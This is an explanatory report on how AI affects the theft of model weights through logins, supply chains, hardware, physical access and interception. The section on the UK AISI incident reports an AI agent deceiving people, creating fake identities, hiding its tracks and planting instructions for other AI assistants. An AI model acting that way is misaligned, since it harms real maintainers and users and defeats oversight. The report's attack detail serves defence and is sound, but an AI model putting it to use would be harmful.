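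A hardware security key is a small device that plugs into a computer. When an employee registers the key with a website, it creates a secret number for that site's address and keeps it on the device. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the key uses the secret to compute a response that the site can check. A phishing page has a different address, so the key won't produce a response that the real site accepts.

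A security key's protection doesn't depend on the employee noticing anything, so a better-written email doesn't weaken it. A stolen or guessed password is nearly useless without the key. RAND recommends these keys from security level 2. If a company requires them on every account, they probably cancel most of the advantage AI gives password thieves.

Attackers can still try to get around the key. If a company lets employees who lose their keys back in after a phone call, an attacker can call the help desk and pretend to be one of them. Some systems also keep an older, less secure login method as a backup. RAND scores the use of less secure login methods as a separate route, at 1 for OC1 and OC2, 2 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5. A company can remove much of this risk by giving each employee a spare key and requiring anyone who loses both to appear in person.

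An attacker can also get around the login by stealing a session. After an employee logs in, the website gives the browser a temporary token so that the employee doesn't have to log in again for every page. Malicious software on the laptop may be able to copy this token, which would let the attacker use the account without the password or the key. Short sessions and tokens that work on only one device make this harder.

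Keys also protect only the accounts that require them. Contractors may log in through systems that the AI company doesn't control. The thieves who stole customer data from the retailer Target first broke into a company that serviced its heating and air conditioning. Within the AI company, Nevo and colleagues worry about people in legal or administrative jobs who have emergency access to very sensitive systems. Some of these people know little about technology.

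A key only proves who is logging in. It doesn't stop an employee whom a rival has recruited or planted, or an honest engineer who runs a program or shares a file because a supposed colleague asked. Requiring a second person to approve any new access to the weights helps, because the attacker then has to deceive someone who wasn't part of the original conversation.

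## Software and hardware supply chains

A supply chain attack reaches a company through something it buys, downloads or hires. An AI lab that patches its servers and gives every employee a security key is still exposed, because it runs other people's code on machines that other people built. The supplier may be a volunteer who maintains a small program or a factory that makes circuit boards. AI can help a lot with corrupting the volunteer's program, since that mostly takes writing and patience. Altering a circuit board takes a person with physical access to it, either at the factory or during shipping.

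### One score for two kinds of attack

Nevo and colleagues scored three supply chain routes.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code that the company builds into its own software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to the company's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first row combines software and hardware attacks. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to a network management program from the American company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed them. The row also includes opening and modifying a router in transit, which takes very different resources.

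The 4 for criminal syndicates probably reflects software attacks, since each score describes the best attacker in a class and few syndicates could tamper with a shipment of servers. If hardware had its own row, the scores might be 1 or 2 up to OC3 and much higher for states, but this is a guess.

Vendors probably score lower because a vendor is useful to an attacker only if it has something that helps them reach the weights. AI makes small vendors easier to break into, mainly through the same software flaws and phishing that work against any company.

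### How a laboratory comes to depend on strangers' code

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download packages of ready-made code for common jobs such as reading a file or drawing a chart. Most packages need other packages, which the installer fetches automatically. In 2019 Markus Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average package from npm, the main package collection for JavaScript, meant implicitly trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. A large AI developer can easily end up with thousands of packages, and probably nobody there knows who maintains most of them.

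A package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it. If an attacker plants harmful code in a package used to train or run a model, that code may run on a machine that holds the weights. The attacker then doesn't have to move through most of the network to reach them. Attackers can also exploit accidental flaws in packages, as they would in any other software.

An attacker can persuade a package's maintainers to accept malicious code, steal the login they use to publish new versions, or publish a separate package that people install by mistake.

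Persuading a maintainer to share control is the slowest way to compromise a software supply chain. In 2021 somebody calling himself Jia Tan began sending improvements to XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems. In 2022 other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that the project's only maintainer was too slow and pressed him to share control, which he did. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given its owner access to a great many servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and found the backdoor before most systems had installed that version. The operation required more than two years, competent programming and a few believable personas, but no special access.

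The other two methods are faster. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP published altered versions of Trivy, a free tool that scans software for flaws, and then of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. The altered versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that ran them. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the group got in through Trivy, which they ran as a security check when building their package. In December 2022 an attacker targeted PyTorch, software that many laboratories use to train models, by uploading a package with the same name as one that its test versions needed. For several days PyTorch's installer fetched the attacker's package instead of the real one.

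### Claude Mythos 5 and the fake accounts

In July 2026 an AI tried the slow method on its own initiative. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access so that they could download tools and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs of the company's own model, Mythos 5. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

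In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, using deception that nobody had told it to use. It researched the maintainers, submitted the code, then created several fake accounts and used them to press a maintainer to approve it. When somebody questioned the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent people files containing malicious code and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

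The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

These tactics closely resemble the ones used against XZ Utils, but the model had at most four days to win anyone's trust, so its failure is weak evidence that AI would fail with more time. UK AISI thinks that several attempts nearly succeeded and that the outcome depended on people being alert. One member of the public, for example, suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

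The test does not reliably measure how often models behave this way. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the challenge had no legitimate solution, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also tried the third method. In a separate test, it built a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, believing this was part of a simulation. Anthropic says the model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error connected it. An attacker can upload a package without a maintainer's approval, but still has to get the right people to install it.

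A model's own judgment may not prevent such attacks once the filters are off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the attack in a simulation, editing the model's summary of its earlier work to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 attempts. Five other models often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, they said the attack would harm real people.

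Newer models did better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from models detecting that they are being tested. The answer matters less for weight theft than for other risks, because a thief can choose whichever model complies.

### What AI adds, and what it can't hurry

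One person can keep up only a few false identities, whereas AI could run dozens and do useful work under each name. Suppose an attacker approaches 50 projects and has a 3 percent chance of getting each to accept malicious code. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. The chance is lower if a failure at one project alerts the others, which could well happen once somebody links the accounts.

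An attacker still needs three years to build an account with three years of helpful contributions, unless they buy or steal an old one. Capable AI agents are recent, so any long-term operation that relies on them is probably still earning trust. The lack of a second known case like the XZ backdoor is therefore not very reassuring.

On RAND's scale, AI has probably raised a lone professional's score for corrupting outside code from 2 to 3, and an amateur's from 1 to 2. These guesses are less certain than the ones for software flaws, because they rest on one failed attempt and on what AI can do in related routes of attack.

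Companies can protect themselves somewhat by waiting to install new versions. The malicious LiteLLM versions were online for only hours, so a one-week wait would have avoided them. It wouldn't have stopped the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for 34 days after its release. Waiting also conflicts with the need to install security patches within a day or two. A sensible compromise is to install patches quickly for software that outsiders can reach and delay all other updates, but someone has to decide which of thousands of packages outsiders can reach. AI can help by reading the changes in each new version, which few companies have ever had the staff to do.

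A stricter approach is to limit what any package can do near the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the machines holding the weights run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers could experiment more freely elsewhere on the network. The draft also requires a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data, in case a compromised package gets through the checks.

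The draft applies similar caution to data. Text or code from outside might contain instructions that mislead an AI system reviewing software, like those Mythos 5 planted. The draft would therefore hold all outside data in a separate area for screening. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably detect sophisticated attacks of this kind.

### Where an attacker can alter hardware

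Many parties handle a chip before a laboratory switches it on. The table shows roughly what an attacker would need at each stage.

| Point of insertion | What the attacker needs | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Access to the design files, usually well before production | Designing a small circuit that reviewers miss, or breaking into the design company |
| Manufacture | Control of a factory or a well-placed person in it, and a change that doesn't spoil the product | Planning the change |
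| Shipping | Advance knowledge of the delivery, somebody who can divert it, a workshop and a way to reseal the box | Finding the delivery in stolen records |
| Installation | A technician or contractor with access to the building | Preparing the altered part |

The best-documented cases involve shipping. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 document from the US National Security Agency (NSA) describing how its staff intercepted network equipment being shipped to surveillance targets, took it to a secret location, installed implants, repacked it and sent it on. One implant took several months to make contact with the agency. AI might have helped the NSA choose which parcels to intercept, but the agency also had people who could divert them without the customer finding out, which a criminal group would struggle to arrange.

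An attacker can also become the supplier. In September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded. The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence had made the devices through front companies. According to Reuters, fake online shops helped make the pager's unusual battery look like an ordinary product. AI could now produce such shops in an afternoon, but they were a small part of an operation that also needed a workshop, explosives and years of secrecy.

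There is much less public evidence of tampering inside ordinary factories. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. Such attacks may be rare or just hard to find.

Tampering earlier in the supply chain affects more machines but gives inspectors more chances to find it. Suppose a laboratory buys 10,000 chips and thoroughly inspects 500 of them. If an attacker altered five chips during shipping, the inspectors have about a 23 percent chance of picking at least one. If the attacker altered the design, all 500 contain the change, and inspectors need to recognise it only once. That may still be difficult, because a modern chip has billions of components and the inspectors may have no trustworthy copy to compare it with.

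### Backdoors that the maker plants

RAND treats a backdoor in the products or methods that control access as a separate route, and gives even the strongest states a score of only 2 on it. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, for less than $6 million. The company sold rigged machines to governments around the world for decades. The price was within the budget of an OC4 operation, but keeping the ownership secret required two intelligence services and the cooperation of the company's managers.

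The XZ Utils backdoor suggests that RAND's low scores don't apply equally to open-source products. It affected the program that many administrators use to log in to servers, and its author gained control of XZ by writing good code and wearing down a volunteer. Nobody has established who was behind it, though many researchers suspect a state. But little of the visible work required a state's powers, so AI could plausibly put this kind of attack within reach of a criminal syndicate.

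### A chip that leaks the weights by radio

A hardware Trojan is a circuit that somebody adds to a chip without the buyer's knowledge. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) built one that hides a model's weights in ordinary Wi-Fi signals. Each Wi-Fi transmission starts with a fixed pattern that helps the receiver synchronise. The Trojan slightly weakens parts of this pattern to encode one byte of the weights, and a second device within range collects the bytes.

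The number of transmissions needed is

*N* = (number of weights × bits per weight) ÷ (8 × bytes leaked per transmission)

The Trojan increased the logic on the programmable chip by only about 1 percent. With a fast, stable connection, it could leak the largest of the four models tested within two hours. Radio noise changes some bits, but models tolerate a few errors, and the thief can collect the weights several times and take the majority value of each bit.

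This demonstration was for small wireless devices, such as cameras that recognise objects, not data-centre chips. The prototype left out the AI accelerator, and the researchers supplied the weights from outside. A data-centre chip usually has no Wi-Fi transmitter, and the method would be too slow for a leading model even if it did. At one byte per transmission and 3,000 transmissions a second, sending two terabytes would take about 21 years.

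A Trojan in a data centre would be better suited to leaking something small, such as an encryption key. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, and earlier research on this kind of hidden channel mostly aimed to steal keys. The thief would still need another way to copy the encrypted weights. The demonstration also assumes that the attacker is the design company or the factory, or has paid one of them to cooperate, so it provides little evidence about whether an outsider could get the Trojan into the chip.

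### Design work and firmware

AI can help most with the parts of a hardware attack that are done on a computer. A team designing a Trojan has to understand the original circuit, find a place to hide the addition and check that the chip still passes its tests. This work takes skilled labour, and if AI made it cheaper, a state might attempt more such projects. A criminal gang would still lack a factory willing to make the chip, however good its design.

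Firmware is the software stored in a device that starts it up and controls its basic functions. Finding flaws in firmware or writing a malicious version is ordinary software work, and an attacker may be able to install the malicious version remotely through the maker's update system. The inputs that limit firmware attacks therefore mostly resemble those that limit software attacks, even though RAND's category would put a server with malicious firmware under equipment. The exception is a device that accepts firmware changes only from someone who connects to it directly.

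Makers sign each version of their firmware with a secret key, and the chip runs only versions with a valid signature. To install altered firmware, an attacker needs either the key or a flaw in the signature check. In 2023 a ransomware gang broke into the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and published files that included such keys. AI makes such break-ins easier, so a laboratory's security depends partly on how well its chipmakers protect their own networks.

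### Why the defence has to start years ahead

The *SL5 Standard* is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force of security specialists, including staff of AI companies. It is meant to let laboratories reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. This first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare. It requires several protections for the AI chips that handle the most sensitive models.

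| Requirement | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A secret identity built into each chip, with which it can prove what firmware it is running | Somebody substituting a fake or altered chip |
| Memory that the chip itself can close to the computer around it | An intruder who controls that computer reading the weights |
| Encryption of data passing between chips | Somebody reading the weights off the connections |
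| Only signed firmware and signed programs | An intruder switching off the other protections |
| Tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the processing cores | Somebody opening the chip to read or change it |

Most of these features must be in the chip's design before tapeout, when the designer sends the finished plans to the factory, so a company can't add them after buying the chips. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want laboratories to negotiate with chipmakers while the architecture can still change. They say that existing products fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and makers' security promises generally exclude physical attacks. The draft leaves open whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

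The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked hardware protection for data in use fourth in importance among the field's priorities and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth.

The draft also asks laboratories to inspect important components with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, to keep an inventory of suppliers, and to pass security requirements down to their suppliers' suppliers. Much of this section of the draft only refers readers to existing American government guidance, so it is less specific than the chip requirements. The draft says chipmakers must prevent tampering during design and manufacture, because a backdoor added in the factory could bypass every other protection.

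That leaves the laboratory dependent on the chipmaker, which installs the chips' secret identities and signs their firmware. For the devices that encrypt traffic between sites, the draft reduces this dependence by requiring two in a row from different companies. If each device had an independent 5 percent chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both had one would be 0.25 percent. A laboratory can't put two AI chips in a row like this, because whichever chip does the calculation needs access to the weights.

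## Physical access to machines and buildings

An attacker who can't tamper with a machine before delivery may try to reach it afterwards. Even a short visit can give lasting control, because an intruder can attach a device that records passwords or lets someone else operate the computer remotely. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, since the device can stay in place until a legitimate user unlocks the disk. AI can help prepare such an operation, but someone usually has to be there in person.

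RAND scored seven physical routes. The table also includes a related route, crossing an air gap, which means getting into a network with no outside connection. The last column is an inference from RAND's descriptions.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planting portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Someone to leave the device, and an employee who plugs it in |
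| Direct access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | A person inside, usually with a cover story |
| Access to devices in other places | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Someone at the employee's home, hotel or airport |
| Crossing an air gap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Somebody to carry code in and data out |
| Evading entry controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | A trained intruder, and a way past locks and cameras |
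| Breaking tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | The device itself, a laboratory and time |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | People willing to use violence and risk prison |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Soldiers, or control of the territory |

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the American think tank CSIS, recommends that anyone measuring AI uplift name both the bottleneck a model removes and the physical constraints that remain. On these routes, most of the constraints in the last column remain.

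### Cheap devices

Seven of the eight physical routes in the table are largely closed to weak attackers. The exception is planting a device, which is cheap and fairly safe for the attacker. RAND found an $80 USB drive that types commands as if it were a keyboard, and a $180 cable that gives remote control of a computer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists such a cable at $180. Both devices fit within an amateur's $1,000 budget.

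An attacker who leaves a drive in a car park doesn't have to enter the building and can be far away when somebody plugs it in. In 2008, malicious software infected US Department of Defense computers through a USB device that somebody had found in a car park on a base in the Middle East. The incident led to the creation of US Cyber Command.

An amateur could buy 12 of the $80 drives. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of ending up in a company computer, the chance that at least one did would be 72 percent. But one suspicious employee could spoil the attempt by alerting the security team.

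The amateur's score is still only 2, probably because RAND counts a hijacked laptop as a success only if it leads towards the weights, and in 2024 few amateurs could have got much further than the laptop. AI helps more with getting from the laptop towards the weights than with the planting, because models can now move through a network with little human help. This has probably raised the scores of amateurs and lone professionals from 2 to 3.

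The score is 4 for both criminal syndicates and the strongest states. Even an intelligence service needs an employee to make a mistake, and AI can't guarantee one. RAND considers configuring computers to reject or report unapproved devices more reliable than telling staff not to plug them in.

### Reaching a machine in person

Reaching a sensitive machine takes a person with a reason to be in the building. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. AI could identify a building's cleaning firm from public records, forge a work order and coach the impostor, but someone would still have to enter the building and risk arrest.

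Attackers don't have to take the risk themselves. RAND points out that a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals, which may partly explain why syndicates score 3. The score may also reflect employees, whom RAND puts in the same class as syndicates and who may already have a badge.

Physical methods are not rare in ordinary crime. Almost 12 percent of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches involved a physical element, although RAND notes that its source may define "physical" differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also cite experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, in which 91 percent of attempts to capture sensitive information just by looking around succeeded. Nobody can read a model's weights off a screen, but seeing a password or a network diagram could help a thief with the next step of an attack.

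Employees also take laptops and phones out of the building, away from its guards. Top states score 5 on this route, probably because they can search travellers at the border or enter their hotel rooms. RAND cites news reports that somebody copied the contents of the US commerce secretary's laptop during an official trip to China in 2007. AI could work out an engineer's travel plans from public posts, but it can't give a criminal the authority of a border officer. If a company keeps its weights only on servers, as RAND recommends from security level 2 upwards, a stolen laptop can at most help the thief get into those servers.

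### Locks, cameras and tamper-resistant hardware

Many locks, alarms and cameras run on software, so AI can do more of the work of evading them. Researchers have exploited a flaw in an electronic lock system to copy hotel master keys. Activists got into hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras and, in some cases, the customers' internal networks. An intruder with that access could look for blind spots or switch cameras off.

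The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that building-control systems are more important targets when the attacker is a state. Lava Labs lists insecure facility systems among the top ten risks to AI data centres, according to SecurityWeek.

A syndicate that can already hire burglars may lack the skill to defeat the electronics, so AI could raise its score from 1 to 2. An amateur gains less, because someone still has to enter the building once the door is unlocked. AI does not make human guards or mechanical locks easier to get past.

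Tamper-resistant hardware protects secrets, such as encryption keys, from someone who already has the device. Researchers have defeated some protections by freezing memory chips so that data lingers in them, by disturbing a chip's clock so that it skips instructions, and by firing lasers at transistors. RAND thinks this expertise probably develops only in large organisations that carry out many physical attacks.

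AI could suggest experiments and interpret the results, which might raise an OC4 attacker's score from 2 to 3, but it can't supply the device. An attacker can buy identical chips to practice on, but only a few chips hold the key they want, and a failed attempt may destroy one of those. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that AI chips could erase their sensitive data when they detect tampering.

### Breaking in by force

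At one Chicago data centre, robbers incapacitated the guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The robbery shows that criminals can attack a data centre, but these robbers took equipment they could sell. A thief who wants model weights also needs to get them in readable form.

A thief also needs time to copy the weights. Copying two terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, so if guards arrive within five minutes, the thief has less than a fifth of the file. Stealing the storage devices is quicker, so the weights on them need to be encrypted and the keys kept elsewhere. AI could improve the plan for such a raid, but it can't speed up the connection or make people willing to fight a guard.

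### Crossing an air gap

An air gap stops an attacker from working entirely over the internet, but people still have to move software and data in and out. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware that had used USB drives to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. Almost half exploited a software flaw to run automatically when somebody inserted the drive, and AI makes such flaws easier to find.

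The hard part of an attack by USB drive is often getting the drive to the right computer. Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Yahoo News reported that the operation behind it set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the enrichment plant at Natanz with a USB device. AI could help create convincing front companies, but a similar plan would still depend on a person getting inside.

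Once inside, the software may have to wait for instructions until someone carries another drive in and out. An AI model that could make decisions on the spot would help the attacker, but a capable one is a large file to smuggle in. A person may also have to carry the weights out. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, so security staff have to check what people carry as well as what is sent over the network.

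Air gaps also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that classified networks that were supposed to be isolated had unintended communication about 300 times a year. An attacker may also disrupt an important service, hoping that staff will connect outside equipment to repair it. At security level 5, RAND therefore recommends refusing to connect such equipment even during a serious failure. AI has probably helped syndicates less here than against connected networks, and their score of 2 may not have risen by a full point.

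### When the host government controls the ground

In its scores, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to copy the weights in secret. It says companies will find it much harder to protect their weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets within their own borders.

During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. The army could do this because it controlled the territory, even though it is not one of the world's leading hacking organisations. Seizing a site abroad takes substantial resources and invites retaliation, but a government acting at home has less to fear and may need only a court order.

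AI developers are placing computing power in more countries. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. Two months later OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, near Narvik. The UAE and Norway have very different governments, but each has legal power over the buildings on its soil. A site must hold a model's weights to run the model, so its location determines which government could demand or seize a copy.

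The developer can keep the encryption keys in another country and cut off a site that the government enters. The government would then have to extract the weights or keys from the hardware, but it could keep the machines for years while it tried. It would also risk losing access to new chips and models, which may be the stronger deterrent. AI might help the government's engineers attack the hardware, but the government already has physical access, which is the hardest thing for other attackers to get.

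### What the SL5 Standard requires of buildings

Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, without windows unless safety codes require them. Everyone enters through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an employee. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort, so someone posing as a cleaner or repair technician could no longer work alone.

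The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and requires shielding against radio emissions. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is accessible, or within 15 if it is locked away. Fences and other outer barriers are meant to help detect intruders before they reach the protected rooms.

The whole protected network must be air-gapped. This suits a laboratory that uses its best models mainly for its own research, which is the draft's main case, but not a model that customers reach over the internet.

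Within that network, the draft places the weights in separate enclaves, each confined to one building. Enclaves can't connect directly to one another, and any transfer that exceeds the cap on outgoing data must travel on encrypted drives. A company that trains one model at several sites might have to move drives between them every day, and according to the draft, such training may be infeasible. Thieves could also steal the drives in transit, though they would need the encryption keys to read them.

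Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to isolate power and cooling systems that several protected areas share. The company's own security chief or site manager would certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives as much assurance as government accreditation. Relying on an employee is a serious weakness, because the employee's own company would pay for any delay.

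### Why construction has to start early

The Security Level 5 task force wants laboratories to be able to reach level 5 within months of deciding to, which is possible only if a suitable building already exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, this level of security will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research, so the most valuable weights might exist before there is anywhere safe enough to keep them.

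In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He proposes that the US government start with a feasibility study, then fund small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch, and finally build full-scale facilities at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The pilot sites could also serve as emergency storage if a company discovers after training that a model needs much stronger protection.

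Attackers' software improves much faster than anyone can construct an air-gapped building, as the rapid progress on AISI's Zero Energy range showed. A company that waits for proof that it needs such a building could then spend years without one. Building early is also risky, because the hardware and the way companies train models may change before the building opens.

The rules are still changing too. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and other input from 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. The US standards agency, NIST, has since begun work on one. Its agenda for a July workshop included a session on facility construction and physical security (NIST, 2026). According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the agency accepted comments on its draft guidance until 25 September. Companies that start building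 before the guidance is final have to guess what it will require, and walls and power systems are expensive to change later.

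## Intercepting communications and reading emissions

Weights sometimes leave a building legitimately, for example when a company sends a new model to a data centre abroad. An attacker who controls part of the path can copy the data as it passes, without entering anything the company owns. Intelligence services call this signals intelligence. The attacker has to collect the signal, decrypt it and make sense of it, and AI affects these three tasks very differently. A related method measures what a machine gives off while it works, such as radio waves.

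RAND scored three routes of this kind. The last column is an inference from its descriptions.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | What attackers mostly lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | A position on the line or in the room |
| Flaws in encryption and authentication | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Mathematical insight and computing power |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | A position near the machine, and rare expertise |

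### Getting onto the line

Most long-distance data travels as light through glass fibres. Someone with access to a fibre, or to the equipment at either end, can divert some of the light and copy everything the fibre carries. The best places to do this are the stations where undersea cables come ashore, the exchange points where networks connect, and telephone companies' sites.

A government can order or persuade the operators of these places to give it access. In 2013 the Guardian, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the British agency GCHQ had tapped more than 200 fibre-optic cables with the help of the companies that ran them. The Washington Post reported the same year that GCHQ and the NSA were copying data from the private links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. Neither company fully encrypted those links at the time. The copying of this data is probably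 the closest public precedent for intercepting weights, because AI developers also move large files between their own sites.

A criminal group can't give such orders or build up the access that some agencies have had for decades, and AI doesn't change that. When a developer opens a data centre abroad, the path of the cable affects which governments can record the traffic.

Some eavesdropping needs less power. RAND notes that Soviet spies were using laser microphones to listen from up to 1,600 feet away as early as 1947. It also notes that a crude one now costs a few dollars in parts, but someone still has to aim it at the right window.

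Breaking into a telephone company is a more serious exception. In 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several American telecom companies. The hackers stole call records, intercepted some people's private communications and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, all in a country China doesn't control. An intrusion like this mostly takes skills that AI now has, so a criminal syndicate's score for eavesdropping may have risen from 2 to 3. The intruder would probably get calls and messages rather than weights, because a large developer may send weights over its own leased fibres.

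### Why weights in transit depend on encryption

A tap yields only scrambled data if the company encrypts its traffic, and RAND recommends from security level 2 that weights never travel over unencrypted or public channels. To encrypt a file in transit, the two computers usually first agree on a secret key, often 256 bits long, and a fast cipher then scrambles the file with it. Somebody may be recording the line while they agree on the key, so they use a public-key method, which relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to set and very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest public-key methods, relies on the difficulty of finding which two prime numbers were multiplied to get a very large number.

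An eavesdropper who solves the problem gets the key and can decrypt everything it protected. The size of the file slows down a thief inside the network but not an eavesdropper, because the company itself is sending the file at full speed.

A flaw in authentication lets an attacker impersonate a trusted computer or forge a signature. In 2011 somebody broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. The break-in took hacking skill, but whoever used the certificates also had to redirect the victims' traffic, which is much easier with control of a national network.

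RAND expected that only a few capable states could break the basic methods of encryption. That ability is very expensive to develop but costs little to use. RAND thinks a state could easily use it 10,000 times a year, although each use adds to the risk of discovery.

The main obstacle to breaking ciphers has been a lack of mathematical insight, and secret agencies have sometimes had that insight long before it was published. Academics published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by 1974, when the NSA already knew about it. An AI that produces new mathematics could therefore supply what attackers have lacked most.

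### Two kinds of AI progress in 2026

AI can help a codebreaker by doing the programming or by finding new mathematics, and there were examples of both in 2026. In September, AI coding agents helped break the public record for factoring an RSA number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines.

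This was progress in programming, and it moves the limit only a little. For the best published method of factoring a large number *N*, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By this estimate, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much computing as factoring an 896-bit one. That fits Weis's warning that many organisations with large fleets of processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. A 2,048-bit number, a common size today, takes about 35 billion times as much computing as the 896-bit one. Cheap programming can't close that gap, so an attacker would need a better method or a large quantum computer.

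Engineers have prepared for quantum computers by designing post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard for those computers too. The main American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices with results that one of its internal models found. The most prominent result is a new quantum algorithm that attacks some problems on lattices with extra structure, the type both standards use.

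The algorithm is new mathematics, but it doesn't break the lattice-based cryptography standards. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it would need vastly more computation against them than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The result still matters because, if the standards were scaled up in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

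The group expects others to improve the attack soon, and says the key question is whether the improvements will make systems in use easier to break. It still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far fewer resources. It also advises companies to combine methods that rely on different mathematics and to make each one easy to replace. Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, which is mildly reassuring because its model is evidently good at this kind of work.

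### The warning of December 2026

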